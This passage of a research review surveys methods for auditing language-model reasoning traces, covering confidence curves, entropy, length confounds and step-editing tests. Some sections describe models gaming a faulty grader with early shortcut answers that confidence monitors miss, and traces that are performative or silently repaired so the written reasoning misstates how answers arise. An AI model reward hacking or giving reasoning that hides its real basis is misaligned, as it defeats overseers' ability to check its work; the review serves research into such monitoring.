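If right and wrong answers tend to have different curves, an auditor could use the curve to flag wrong answers without knowing the right ones. Wang and colleagues add a trace's average confidence in its final answer to the average rise per step:

score = average of p₀ to pₖ + (pₖ − p₀) ÷ k

Here p₀ is the confidence before the first step and pₖ is the confidence after the last of k steps. The pencil trace scores 0.59 + 0.24 = 0.83 for its wrong answer. Across seven models and four test sets, choosing the highest-scoring of five traces was 0.7 percentage points more accurate on average than a majority vote of all five.

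They also found reasoning errors in about 20% of traces with correct answers, and trained a decision tree on features of the curve to flag traces that might contain errors. Resampling the flagged traces raised accuracy by 13% on average when a response counted as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, use a weighted average that counts later steps more:

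score = Σ wᵢqᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(β × i ÷ T)

In this formula, qᵢ is the probability of the model's final answer after step i of T, and β sets how much more the later steps count. On four multiple-choice test sets, the score had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.82 to 0.92 with Llama 3 8B. Token entropy over the whole output had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.59. A cruder version of the curve, which records only whether the final answer was the most probable one at each step, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.87.

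Yu and colleagues conclude that later steps are more informative, but their weighting improved AUROC by less than 0.01 over a plain average. None of the scores they compare uses the last confidence reading alone, so it isn't clear how much the earlier readings add. The method also needs a fixed list of answer options that begin with different tokens.

With β at 5, the pencil trace's wrong answer scores 0.96. This is because the model's confidence is high at every step after its error, and the score rewards late confidence.

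Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, use a search procedure to find the rules that best separate correct traces from incorrect ones, instead of relying on averages. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "confidence stays above 0.8 from step 2 to step 6". The rules for incorrect traces were similar across four sets of reasoning problems, while those for correct traces varied more. The best thresholds also differed between questions, so the researchers trained a network to set them for each question. They measure the average token probability in each step, not confidence in the final answer, so their measure has the weaknesses of other token scores. S2 would score 0.81 because four of its five tokens were almost certain.

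### Does uncertainty fall at every step?

In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Xinghao Zhao tests whether a model's uncertainty about its final answer keeps falling as it reasons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one reasoning trace for each of 300 grade-school mathematics problems. After each step, Zhao sampled five continuations of up to 150 tokens from the model and computed the entropy of their answers. A trace passed if entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) from one step to the next, so a trace with five identical answers after every step would pass even though its entropy never fell.

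Of the 221 traces that passed, 68.8% ended in a correct answer, compared with 46.8% of the 79 that failed. The size of the total drop did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06). Zhao attributes this to some traces converging quickly on a wrong answer, which also produces a large drop.

Accuracy did fall as the number of rises increased. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it was 63.7% with no rises, 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. Overall accuracy with at least one rise was 30.4%.

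The 22-point gap on the first 300 problems is probably too large. Three more runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 points, and the full set of 1,319 problems gave 11.5. The same model solved about 90% of the full set but only 63% of the 300 problems drawn at random from it. Chance can't explain that difference, so the first run must have differed in some other way. The early readings may also be unreliable. Full traces averaged 235 tokens, so some of the 150-token continuations probably stopped before reaching an answer, and the software may have recorded an intermediate number instead.

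The entropy test isn't clearly better than simpler ones. One measure ranks problems by a score and averages the error rate as the auditor accepts more of them, so lower is better. The entropy test got 0.311, while ranking the shortest traces first got 0.310. Entropy has more chances to rise in longer traces, but the test still predicted correctness after Zhao controlled for length. When each method answered only the 74% of problems it ranked highest, agreement among three complete traces gave 70.6% accuracy and the entropy test gave 68.8%. Agreement also used fewer tokens, about 830 per problem compared with about 1,500 for the entropy test.

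Zhao's calibration error for token probabilities, not the sampled answers, rises from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This may only show that problems with long solutions are harder, not that confidence gets worse within individual traces. At the first step, every problem had a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, and average confidence hardly changed at later steps, so the calibration error is roughly 0.81 minus the accuracy. For all 300 problems, that is 0.81 − 0.63, or 0.18. At most 42 traces had an eighth step, and an error of 0.312 there implies that only about half of them ended in a correct answer.

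### Which answer is in the lead?

Entropy doesn't show which answer is most likely. In the pencil trace, it rises only from 0.48 to 0.57 bits at S2, even though the most likely answer changes from 4 to 4.50. With five samples at each cut, there is a 39% chance that all five answers are 4 before S2 and all five are 4.50 after it. Entropy would then be zero both times, and Zhao's test would not flag S2, even though that step made the answer wrong.

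Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, kept the whole distribution of answers instead. They cut traces every 16 tokens and drew 16 continuations at each cut, using 16 open models and four sets of questions. Two traces for the same question could have similar entropy curves but different leading answers.

They sort failures by what happened to the correct answer:

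- **Never discovered:** it never led.
- **Escape:** it led at first but not at the end.
- **Failed rescue:** it took the lead partway through and lost it again.
- **Stochastic miss:** it led at the end, but the model happened to give another answer.

The pencil trace is an escape. Only escapes and failed rescues have a step at which the model lost the right answer, so there is no such step to find in a "never discovered" failure. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these failures. Sorting failures this way requires knowing the correct answer. When two answers are nearly tied, the lead can also appear to change by chance, because only 16 samples are used. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation.

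### When the model settles on an answer

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses forced answers to find the step with the largest rise in confidence. In gpt-oss-20b traces on competition mathematics, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Its position depended mainly on the model. It often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 traces, but after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b traces. Later steps often contained doubts and rechecks, but these hardly affected the answer.

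These figures exclude questions that the model answered correctly without a trace. They also exclude traces that raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This selection favors curves with a large jump and should leave mostly traces with correct answers, so the figures are of little use for understanding how models reach wrong ones.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call text performative reasoning when it reads like deliberation but the model is already confident of its answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B using forced answers and a probe trained to predict the model's final answer. They compared both methods with a monitor, a second language model that read the text so far and named an answer only if the text had indicated one.

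On MMLU, the probe and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a sizeable gap remained even on the hard questions.

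Some of the written hesitation did reflect uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realizations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Boppana and colleagues report that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but the confident traces still had almost half as many per step as the others. The shifts sometimes came before the written changes of mind and sometimes after them.

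Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to measure how often a model's internal commitment to an answer doesn't match what it has written. Using the logit lens, they counted a model as committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and they counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared in it. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the two measures matched on 61.9% of steps. Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of about 168,000 mismatches as "confabulated steps", which they describe as text that continues after the model has settled on its answer.

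The 58.0% figure is less reliable than this description suggests. A step counts as confabulated if there is a mismatch and the correct answer's probability moves by less than 0.02. The test doesn't check that the model had committed to an answer, so a step also qualifies if the answer has already appeared in the text while its probability stays low. This seems to happen, since the written answer tended to come before the commitment signal on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions. About 85% of confabulated steps were also in traces where the signal did not come two or more steps before the written answer.

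There is better evidence that many of these steps contribute little. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when a trace was cut at one of them than when it was cut at a random step, although this could partly be because such steps come later in the trace. Li and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.42 between how much traces improved accuracy and how closely the timing agreed, but the correlation was +0.09 without one graph-planning benchmark.

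Because Li and colleagues track only the correct answer, their method can't detect commitment to a wrong one. In the pencil trace, the probability of 4 is below 0.3 from S2 onward, so the model would count as uncommitted even though it is almost fully committed to 4.50. A plain text match would also find a 4 in S1, where it is the number of pencils, and count the text as having reached the answer. S4 would then count as a confabulated step because the probability of 4 only falls from 0.02 to 0.01.

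In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that tracking the probability of the correct answer can fail badly as a way to detect shortcuts, where a model gets its answer from a hint or a flaw in its training but still writes a plausible derivation. They treated high answer confidence early in the trace as a sign of a shortcut. This method did detect shortcuts with an AUROC of 0.947 when a hidden pattern in mathematics questions gave away the correct answer.

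Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with a faulty grader that also accepted any number divisible by 5. The model learned to settle early on wrong answers that the grader would accept, and the AUROC fell to 0.100, meaning that the method ranked a shortcut below a genuine derivation nine times out of ten. Measuring agreement among sampled answers, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer, still gave an AUROC of 0.941. These mathematics tests used difficult questions. On easy questions, models often settle early without any shortcut, so early confidence would probably flag many sound traces.

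## What else does a confidence score measure?

A confidence score can be high because the question was easy, even if the trace is unsound. The score can also depend on the trace's length and wording. Before relying on it, an auditor needs to know how well it predicts correctness when these three factors are held constant.

### Easy and hard questions

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example of how mixing easy and hard questions can make a poor confidence score look good. A model writes ten traces for each of two questions, and gets nine right on the first and one right on the second. Every trace for the first question scores 1, and every trace for the second scores 0. The AUROC over all 20 traces is 0.9. For either question alone it is 0.5, because that question's right and wrong traces all have the same score.

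A within-problem comparison avoids this by pairing right and wrong traces only when they answer the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how the two kinds of comparison combine:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both traces answer the same question. In the example, λ is 18 of 100 pairs, or 0.18. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.99, or 0.90. When a study has only one trace per question, λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC can't show that the score distinguishes good traces from bad ones.

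Difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut scored 192,315 traces from DeepSeek-R1 without using the traces at all. Each trace's score was the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right, and for 92% of problems there was only one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.873. (A probe of hidden states had the same weakness, with an AUROC of 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems.)

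Zhou and colleagues ran both comparisons on token scores, using five models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond problems. One score is the gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the 20th most likely, averaged over the trace. Its pooled AUROC was 0.799, but its AUROC was only 0.583 on pairs from the same problem, which made up about 1% of all pairs. When each problem had equal weight, the within-problem AUROC was 0.615 for both this score and DeepConf's token confidence, and 0.53 for entropy.

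The gap score was better at ranking questions. In 74% of pairs of questions, its average was higher for the question that the model answered correctly more often. Part of this advantage came from questions that the model always or never got right. Without them, the figure fell to 67%, and the remaining lead over 61.5% could be due to chance.

Confidence over the first 1,000 tokens was a good indicator of how hard the question was for the model, but it barely predicted whether that particular trace would succeed. Confidence over the final answer's tokens predicted success best in most models, with an average AUROC of 0.633.

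A within-problem comparison doesn't require a measure of difficulty, which is useful because any such measure depends on who is answering. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), for example, defines difficulty as the share of a chosen group of models that get the question wrong. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared attempts at questions with equal difficulty scores and found that stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. That is well above the within-problem results for token scores. But two questions with equal difficulty scores may not be equally hard for a given model, so this control is weaker than repeating the same question.

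### Long and short traces

Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones. In *U-Space* (2026), their median length was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of right traces, depending on the benchmark. Hard questions could explain this, since they take more work and produce more errors. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) therefore tested length and confidence among traces for the same problem.

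The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generated 16 traces for each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 grade-school problems from GSM8K, for a total of 8,000 traces. Mallappa excluded traces that ran out of tokens before answering from the AUROC, because they would have been trivial to flag. Mallappa mainly tested a DeepConf score that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average.

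| Within-problem AUROC | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa first subtracted each problem's average from the confidence scores and from the logarithms of the trace lengths, then fitted a straight line to predict confidence from length. The last row of the table gives the results of ranking traces by the part of the score that the line didn't explain. Both results are close to guessing, although the 95% interval for MATH-500 runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest signal is still possible.

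An auditor with these traces could have done at least as well by counting tokens as by measuring confidence. Confidence may still be related to correctness. When a problem is hard for a model, its confidence may fall and its output may get longer, and controlling for length would then remove some of the difference in confidence.

The score depends on the trace's length partly because it is the minimum of the window averages. If the first three windows average 12, 11 and 13, the score is 11, and a fourth window can lower it but never raise it. Confidence drifts slowly, staying somewhat high or low over long stretches. Averaging doesn't smooth out these drifts, so a longer trace has more chances to include a low stretch. If each token's confidence were instead independent of its neighbors', averaging 2,048 of them would shrink the random variation by a factor of √2,048, or about 45. All the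 windows would then have nearly the same average, and a longer trace would hardly lower the minimum.

Mallappa checked this explanation on single traces of at least 6,144 tokens. The score fell by 0.74 on MATH-500 and 0.40 on GSM8K when computed over the first 6,144 tokens instead of the first 2,048. Shuffling a trace's tokens, which keeps the confidence values but destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. Another test kept the strength of the slow and fast variation but randomized its timing, and the score fell by 1.10 and 0.75, more than in the real traces. Drift alone can therefore explain the fall, even if the reasoning doesn't get worse.

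This explanation fits MATH-500 better than GSM8K. Among correct MATH-500 traces, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for the minimum but only −0.08 for average confidence. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered traces were shorter than one window, so their score was their average confidence, which was lower in longer traces.

A weak signal remained after Mallappa removed the effect of length. Confidence fluctuated more from one token to the next in wrong traces, and a score for this fluctuation had a length-adjusted AUROC of 0.554 on MATH-500 and 0.549 on GSM8K. Combining the score with length was no better than using length alone.

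The study used one small model, and only 31 MATH-500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Mallappa notes that length may relate differently to correctness with the larger models and harder problems where DeepConf reported its gains.

### Wording

Confidence also depends on the kind of text the model is writing. In all five models Zhou and colleagues studied, tokens containing digits, mathematical symbols or punctuation had higher average confidence than tokens containing words. When a word took several tokens, the later ones scored higher than the first, probably because the first token largely determines the rest. The line "20 − 12 = 9" might therefore score higher than the same mistake written out as a sentence. Leaving the later tokens of words out of the average didn't consistently improve the ranking of traces.

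Expressions of doubt also lower the score. In Mallappa's MATH-500 traces, confidence dropped at words such as "Wait" to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average and took about 50 tokens to recover. The dip looked the same in right and wrong traces, although wrong ones had slightly more of these words (6.7 versus 5.8 per thousand tokens). A dip may therefore only show that the model stopped to check its work, whether or not it had made a mistake.

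### Votes weighted by confidence

DeepConf's evidence comes mainly from votes. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per problem and sampled from them. Voting among only the most confident of 512 traces raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it on HMMT. The researchers also built a version that saves computation by finishing a few traces, using them to set a threshold, and then stopping any new trace whose windowed confidence falls below it.

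If dropping the least confident traces improves a vote, the reason may be that this also drops the longest ones, so a vote without the longest traces would be a useful comparison. A vote can also fail even when the score ranks the traces perfectly. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, four of five traces give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the one correct trace scores 2, so the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2.

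With Mallappa's small model, filtering made little difference. On MATH-500, the filtered vote was 89.0% to 92.0% accurate, depending on the score and the share of traces kept, while a vote of all 16 traces reached 92.0%. On GSM8K, the filtered vote ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%, compared with 91.0% for the full vote. Stopping traces early didn't help either. With half the full compute on MATH-500, the best stopping rule reached 88.4%, while sampling fewer traces reached 90.0%.

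Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of using confidence in a vote, with eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Each vote had only eight traces, compared with DeepConf's 512, so a good score was less likely to change the result.

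### Does "confidence geometry" control for length?

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, argue that the whole sequence of token confidences contains more information than its minimum or average. They trained a small network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace's answer is right from this sequence, without the question or the trace's text. "Geometry" refers to how the network's internal representations of right and wrong traces form separate clusters. The traces came from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Mallappa used.

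The study only partly controls for length. It doesn't compare NeuralConf with trace length, and its AUROC pools traces from different questions. One analysis uses only traces of at least 2,048 tokens and reads the last 2,048 of each, and another reads 64 tokens at a time. These restrictions keep the network from counting tokens, but the confidence values it reads may still differ between long and short traces. Liu, Liu and Ran also tested the network on questions it hadn't seen in training, so it couldn't have memorized them, but it could still have learned that low confidence usually means a hard question.

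The voting results do compare traces within a question, but the gains are small. With 128 traces per question, weighting votes by NeuralConf's score raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on competition mathematics, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Each test had 300 questions, so the gains amount to about two, one and two questions, respectively.

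They also tried a filter like DeepConf's, keeping only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings, and accuracy on the MMLU questions fell from 81.7% to 74.7%. They suggest that too few traces remained for the vote, since their filter kept only about 13 of 128, while DeepConf kept about 51.

### Confident errors

Even a score that predicts correctness on average will miss errors that the model makes confidently. In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied traces in which models could run Python code or search Wikipedia. In one question, the model had to find the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The correct option combined two equivalent answers, 98,770 and C(85,3), and the model gave it a probability of 0.99 before using a tool. Python then confirmed both answers, but the model switched to an option that listed only 98,770 and gave this wrong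 option a probability of 0.99.

Three experts each reviewed 240 wrong traces, 80 from each of three models. By majority vote, they judged 45.4% to be high-confidence errors (25.0%, 47.5% and 63.8% for the three models). Zhao and colleagues chose the traces to cover different kinds of failure and included only wrong answers from traces with a working tool call, so the 45.4% is not an estimate of how often confident answers are wrong.

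A separate automatic check gave a much higher figure. GPT-5 picked out 3,514 wrong traces in which the tool's output contradicted the model's answer or was irrelevant to it. When the researchers made the model choose an option at the end of each trace, it gave its own wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8 in 98.2% of cases. By that point the trace has usually named an answer, and the model may just be repeating it. Without a matching figure for correct traces, the result also doesn't show how well this confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

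Sampling more traces may not expose confident errors, because the model can repeat the same mistake. Althoubi measured this as the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives five wrong answers to the pencil problem, four saying 4.50 and one saying 3, the chance is (4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.6. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 0.379 to 0.509.

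Turning on reasoning can reverse what a confidence score indicates. In the same 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but less likely to be correct with reasoning on.

### Does stated confidence depend on the trace?

If a model's stated confidence reflects the quality of its reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models that answer questions about images. These models describe the image, reason about it, answer, and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The paper mainly compared Qwen3-VL-4B with VL-Calibration-4B, the same model trained further to calibrate its confidence better.

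In the first test, the researchers replaced one part of a trace and compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible rating before and after the replacement. The table shows how often these probabilities hardly changed on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
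| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. The instructions for writing the replacements required a different description or line of reasoning with the same final answer. If the replacement was as good as the original, there was no reason for confidence to change. The last row is stronger evidence, since a model that checked its answer against its reasoning should usually show a change in confidence when the answer changes.

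A later test inserted a single error into the description, the reasoning or the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence was only 0.059 higher for the correct version in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.053 higher in VL-Calibration-4B. But some of the errors were hard to spot. Given two versions of the reasoning, another model identified the one with the mistake 72% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also blocked the model from reading parts of its own trace. Confidence fell modestly as they blocked up to 75% of the tokens, but rose again when they blocked all of them. Over ten benchmarks, access to the trace raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average confidence by 0.043 and lowered VL-Calibration-4B's by 0.012, a change too small to distinguish from zero. But an average near zero doesn't prove that a model ignores its trace, because good traces could raise its confidence and bad ones lower it by the same amount.

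The third test examined whether confidence changes when a model expresses doubt. The researchers cut traces just before expressions such as "wait" or "let me recheck" and again at the end of the sentence, and asked the model to rate its confidence at both points. The rating changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and 49.0% for VL-Calibration-4B, and neither model's confidence consistently fell. Token confidence dropped sharply at similar words in Mallappa's traces, so confidence ratings and token confidence may respond quite differently to expressions of doubt.

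The calibration training worked well by the usual measures, cutting average ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 and raising AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could achieve low ECE by learning how often it gets questions of a given difficulty right, without checking its reasoning. The same knowledge would raise AUROC, because these tests compare answers to different questions.

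## What happens when a step is edited?

Editing a step tests its effect on the answer directly, whereas a confidence score can predict a wrong answer without showing which step produced it. To run this test, the auditor keeps the question the same, changes one step, deletes everything after it, lets the model continue, and compares the new answer with the old one.

Suppose the model gets the pencil problem right this time, with S2 reading "20 − 12 = 8" and a final answer of 4. The auditor changes the 8 to a 9. If the model then answers 4.50, the number in S2 probably mattered, because 4.50 follows from the false 9. An answer of 3 would suggest that the edit had disrupted the model in some other way. The model also draws each continuation at random, so the auditor should continue several times from the unedited trace to see how often the answer changes without an edit.

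| Edit | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop after S1 and ask for the answer | Whether the model needs the rest of the trace |
| Deletion | Remove S2 but keep S1 and S3 | Whether the model needs this step |
| Paraphrase | "Taking 12 from 20 leaves 8" | Whether the wording matters |
| Inserted error | "20 − 12 = 9" | Whether the model follows a mistake |
| Inserted noise | A paragraph about the Civil War | Whether the model can return to the problem |
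| Changed premise | Give Ana £30 in the question | Which steps depend on that fact |

### The first tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried several of these edits on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged only four sentences. The researchers truncated the traces after each sentence, inserted mistakes written by another model, paraphrased the traces, and replaced them with rows of dots.

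The effect depended heavily on the task. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers truncated or edited the trace. The last column is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from writing a trace at all.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
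| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can rely on its trace without benefiting from it. Rows of dots didn't raise accuracy on any task, which suggests that extra tokens alone don't help. Paraphrasing the traces also made little difference, so the useful information was probably in their content and not hidden in their wording.

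Larger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may be able to predict the answer without a trace. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers.

Multiple-choice questions can hide the effect of an edit. In one example, the inserted mistake led the model to 6%, which wasn't an option. It chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer. If it had chosen the closest option, its answer would have been correct even though the mistake had carried through the whole trace.

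### What an unchanged answer can mean

Researchers often treat an unchanged answer as evidence that the trace is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces a whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Similarly, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) edits single steps and concludes that the written trace "did not causally determine the output" if the model still gets the right answer.

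That doesn't follow. If the auditor changes the 8 in S2 to a 9 and the model still answers 4, there are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Open correction | The model wrote "wait, 20 − 12 is 8" |
| Ignored | The model worked out the answer from the question |
| Silent repair | The model redid the subtraction from the 20 and 12 in the trace, without correcting the trace |
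| Redundant | The trace also gave the 8 somewhere else |

An auditor can find open corrections by reading the continuation. The answer may well have depended on the trace in these cases, because the trace includes the correction.

To separate the other three, the auditor can first hide the question once the trace is complete and then ask for the answer. A model that ignored the trace should now fail, while a model that used figures from the trace should still answer 4. The auditor can then change every copy of the 8 to a 9. If the step was redundant, the answer should become 4.50. If the model was redoing the subtraction, the answer should stay at 4 until the auditor also changes the 20 or the 12.

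*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* separates open corrections from what it calls silent bypass, but silent bypass could include all three of the other explanations. It also checks whether words that appear only in the edit reappear in the continuation. They reappeared more often when the model went on to give a wrong answer, which is evidence that the inserted content caused the error. The check is less useful when the answer stays right, because a model that silently repairs an error may not repeat it.

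### Long traces usually recover

Reasoning models write much longer traces, which give them more chances to recover from an edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had already solved. They edited each model's own trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the model continue eight times from each edit, producing about 2.9 million continuations.

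They used seven edits:

- **Harmless:** a correct step written by another model, or a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.
- **Noise:** random characters mixed into a step, or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- **Misleading:** a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about something else.

A model counted as having recovered if at least five of its eight answers were right. Most models nearly always recovered. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often.

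Even repeated errors had little effect on the strongest models. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. The edits probably didn't cause some of the small model's failures, since a model that has solved a problem once won't necessarily solve it again.

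Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued the small model's edited traces. The small model recovered in 67.1% of cases with QwQ-32B's edited traces and 65.3% with its own. The stronger model may have been able to solve these problems again whatever the trace contained, so high recovery rates don't show whether the original steps mattered.

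Paraphrasing consistently lowered accuracy, unlike in Lanham and colleagues' short traces. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of doubt. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. Most edits caused a sharp rise in doubt, which faded within about five sentences. In paraphrased traces the share was only 6.8%, and it remained low when the models continued, at 7.6%.

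Loss of doubt may not be the full explanation. The paraphrases rewrote the entire trace up to that point, while the other edits changed only one step. Some paraphrases also changed the content. In a check of 100 paraphrases from each subject, GPT-5.1 classified 7% in mathematics and 8% in logic as not equivalent to the original.

Adding the word "Wait" after each edit tested the explanation more directly. On the logic problems, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when an early edit had switched to an unrelated topic, but by only 3.0 points after an early paraphrase and 0.2 after a late one. Prompting doubt can help a model recover, but it did little to undo the effects of paraphrasing.

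Recovery can also take a lot of extra text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made traces 218% to 239% longer on average, depending on its position. Two models account for much of this increase. Traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model grew by 665% and those from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus by 625%, while the other seven models' traces grew by 53% to 167%. The Phi model's traces also grew by about 400% when the edit was a correct step, so noise wasn't the main reason for their length. Paraphrasing shortened traces by 22% to 62% in seven of the nine models.

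### Silent repair

After finishing its trace, a reasoning model writes a separate answer for the user, often with a short solution. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the trace and the answer agreed after an error was inserted into the trace (*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). GPT-5 wrote the opening of the trace, ending in a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6, and the reasoning model continued from there.

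In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the edited trace, 3 + 4 = 6 and she makes $20. The final answer, which comes after the trace, has the correct sum, 7, and the correct amount, $18, but the output contains no mention of the mistake.

The table shows how often a wrong trace led to a right answer in this way on GSM8K, along with three checks. The R1 models are smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

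| Silent repair | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted error | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| Same test, new problems | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Question hidden | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Answer starts "Based on my thinking above" | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |

The R1 models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 43%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the R1 models' silent repair rate was 41% to 58%.

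Silent repair was much rarer without an inserted error, occurring in 0.2% to 1.9% of GSM8K traces. Those percentages include traces that were right to begin with; among traces that reached a wrong conclusion, about 5% to 11% led to a right answer. That rate is still far below the one for inserted errors, probably because models make their own mistakes on steps they find difficult, whereas all of these models can add 3 and 4. The inserted sum is also an off-policy edit, meaning text the model would be unlikely to write at that point.

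One check tested whether silent repair occurred because the models had memorized the answers to a public benchmark. GPT-5 rewrote the problems with new names and numbers, and silent repair remained common, so memorized answers can't explain it.

The other possible explanation is that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question. When Phan and colleagues hid the question, the repair rate fell, but the R1 models still repaired 41% to 67% of traces, so they must have used information from the trace in those cases. Requiring the answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above" is a weaker check, since a model can write those words and still work from the question.

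In some cases, the model may still be ignoring the trace, especially Qwen3-4B. Its silent repair rate rose from 20% to 81% when the researchers ended the trace immediately after the false sum, so that the model had to solve most of the problem in its answer.

None of these checks shows that a model detects the error. A model that redoes the calculations while writing the answer will probably get 3 + 4 right even if it has not detected the earlier error.

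### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues think the models do detect the error, and they looked for evidence in the hidden states. For 1,000 GSM8K questions, they compared a normal run with a run in which the model silently repaired an inserted error. Both runs ended in the right answer. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer and took the difference:

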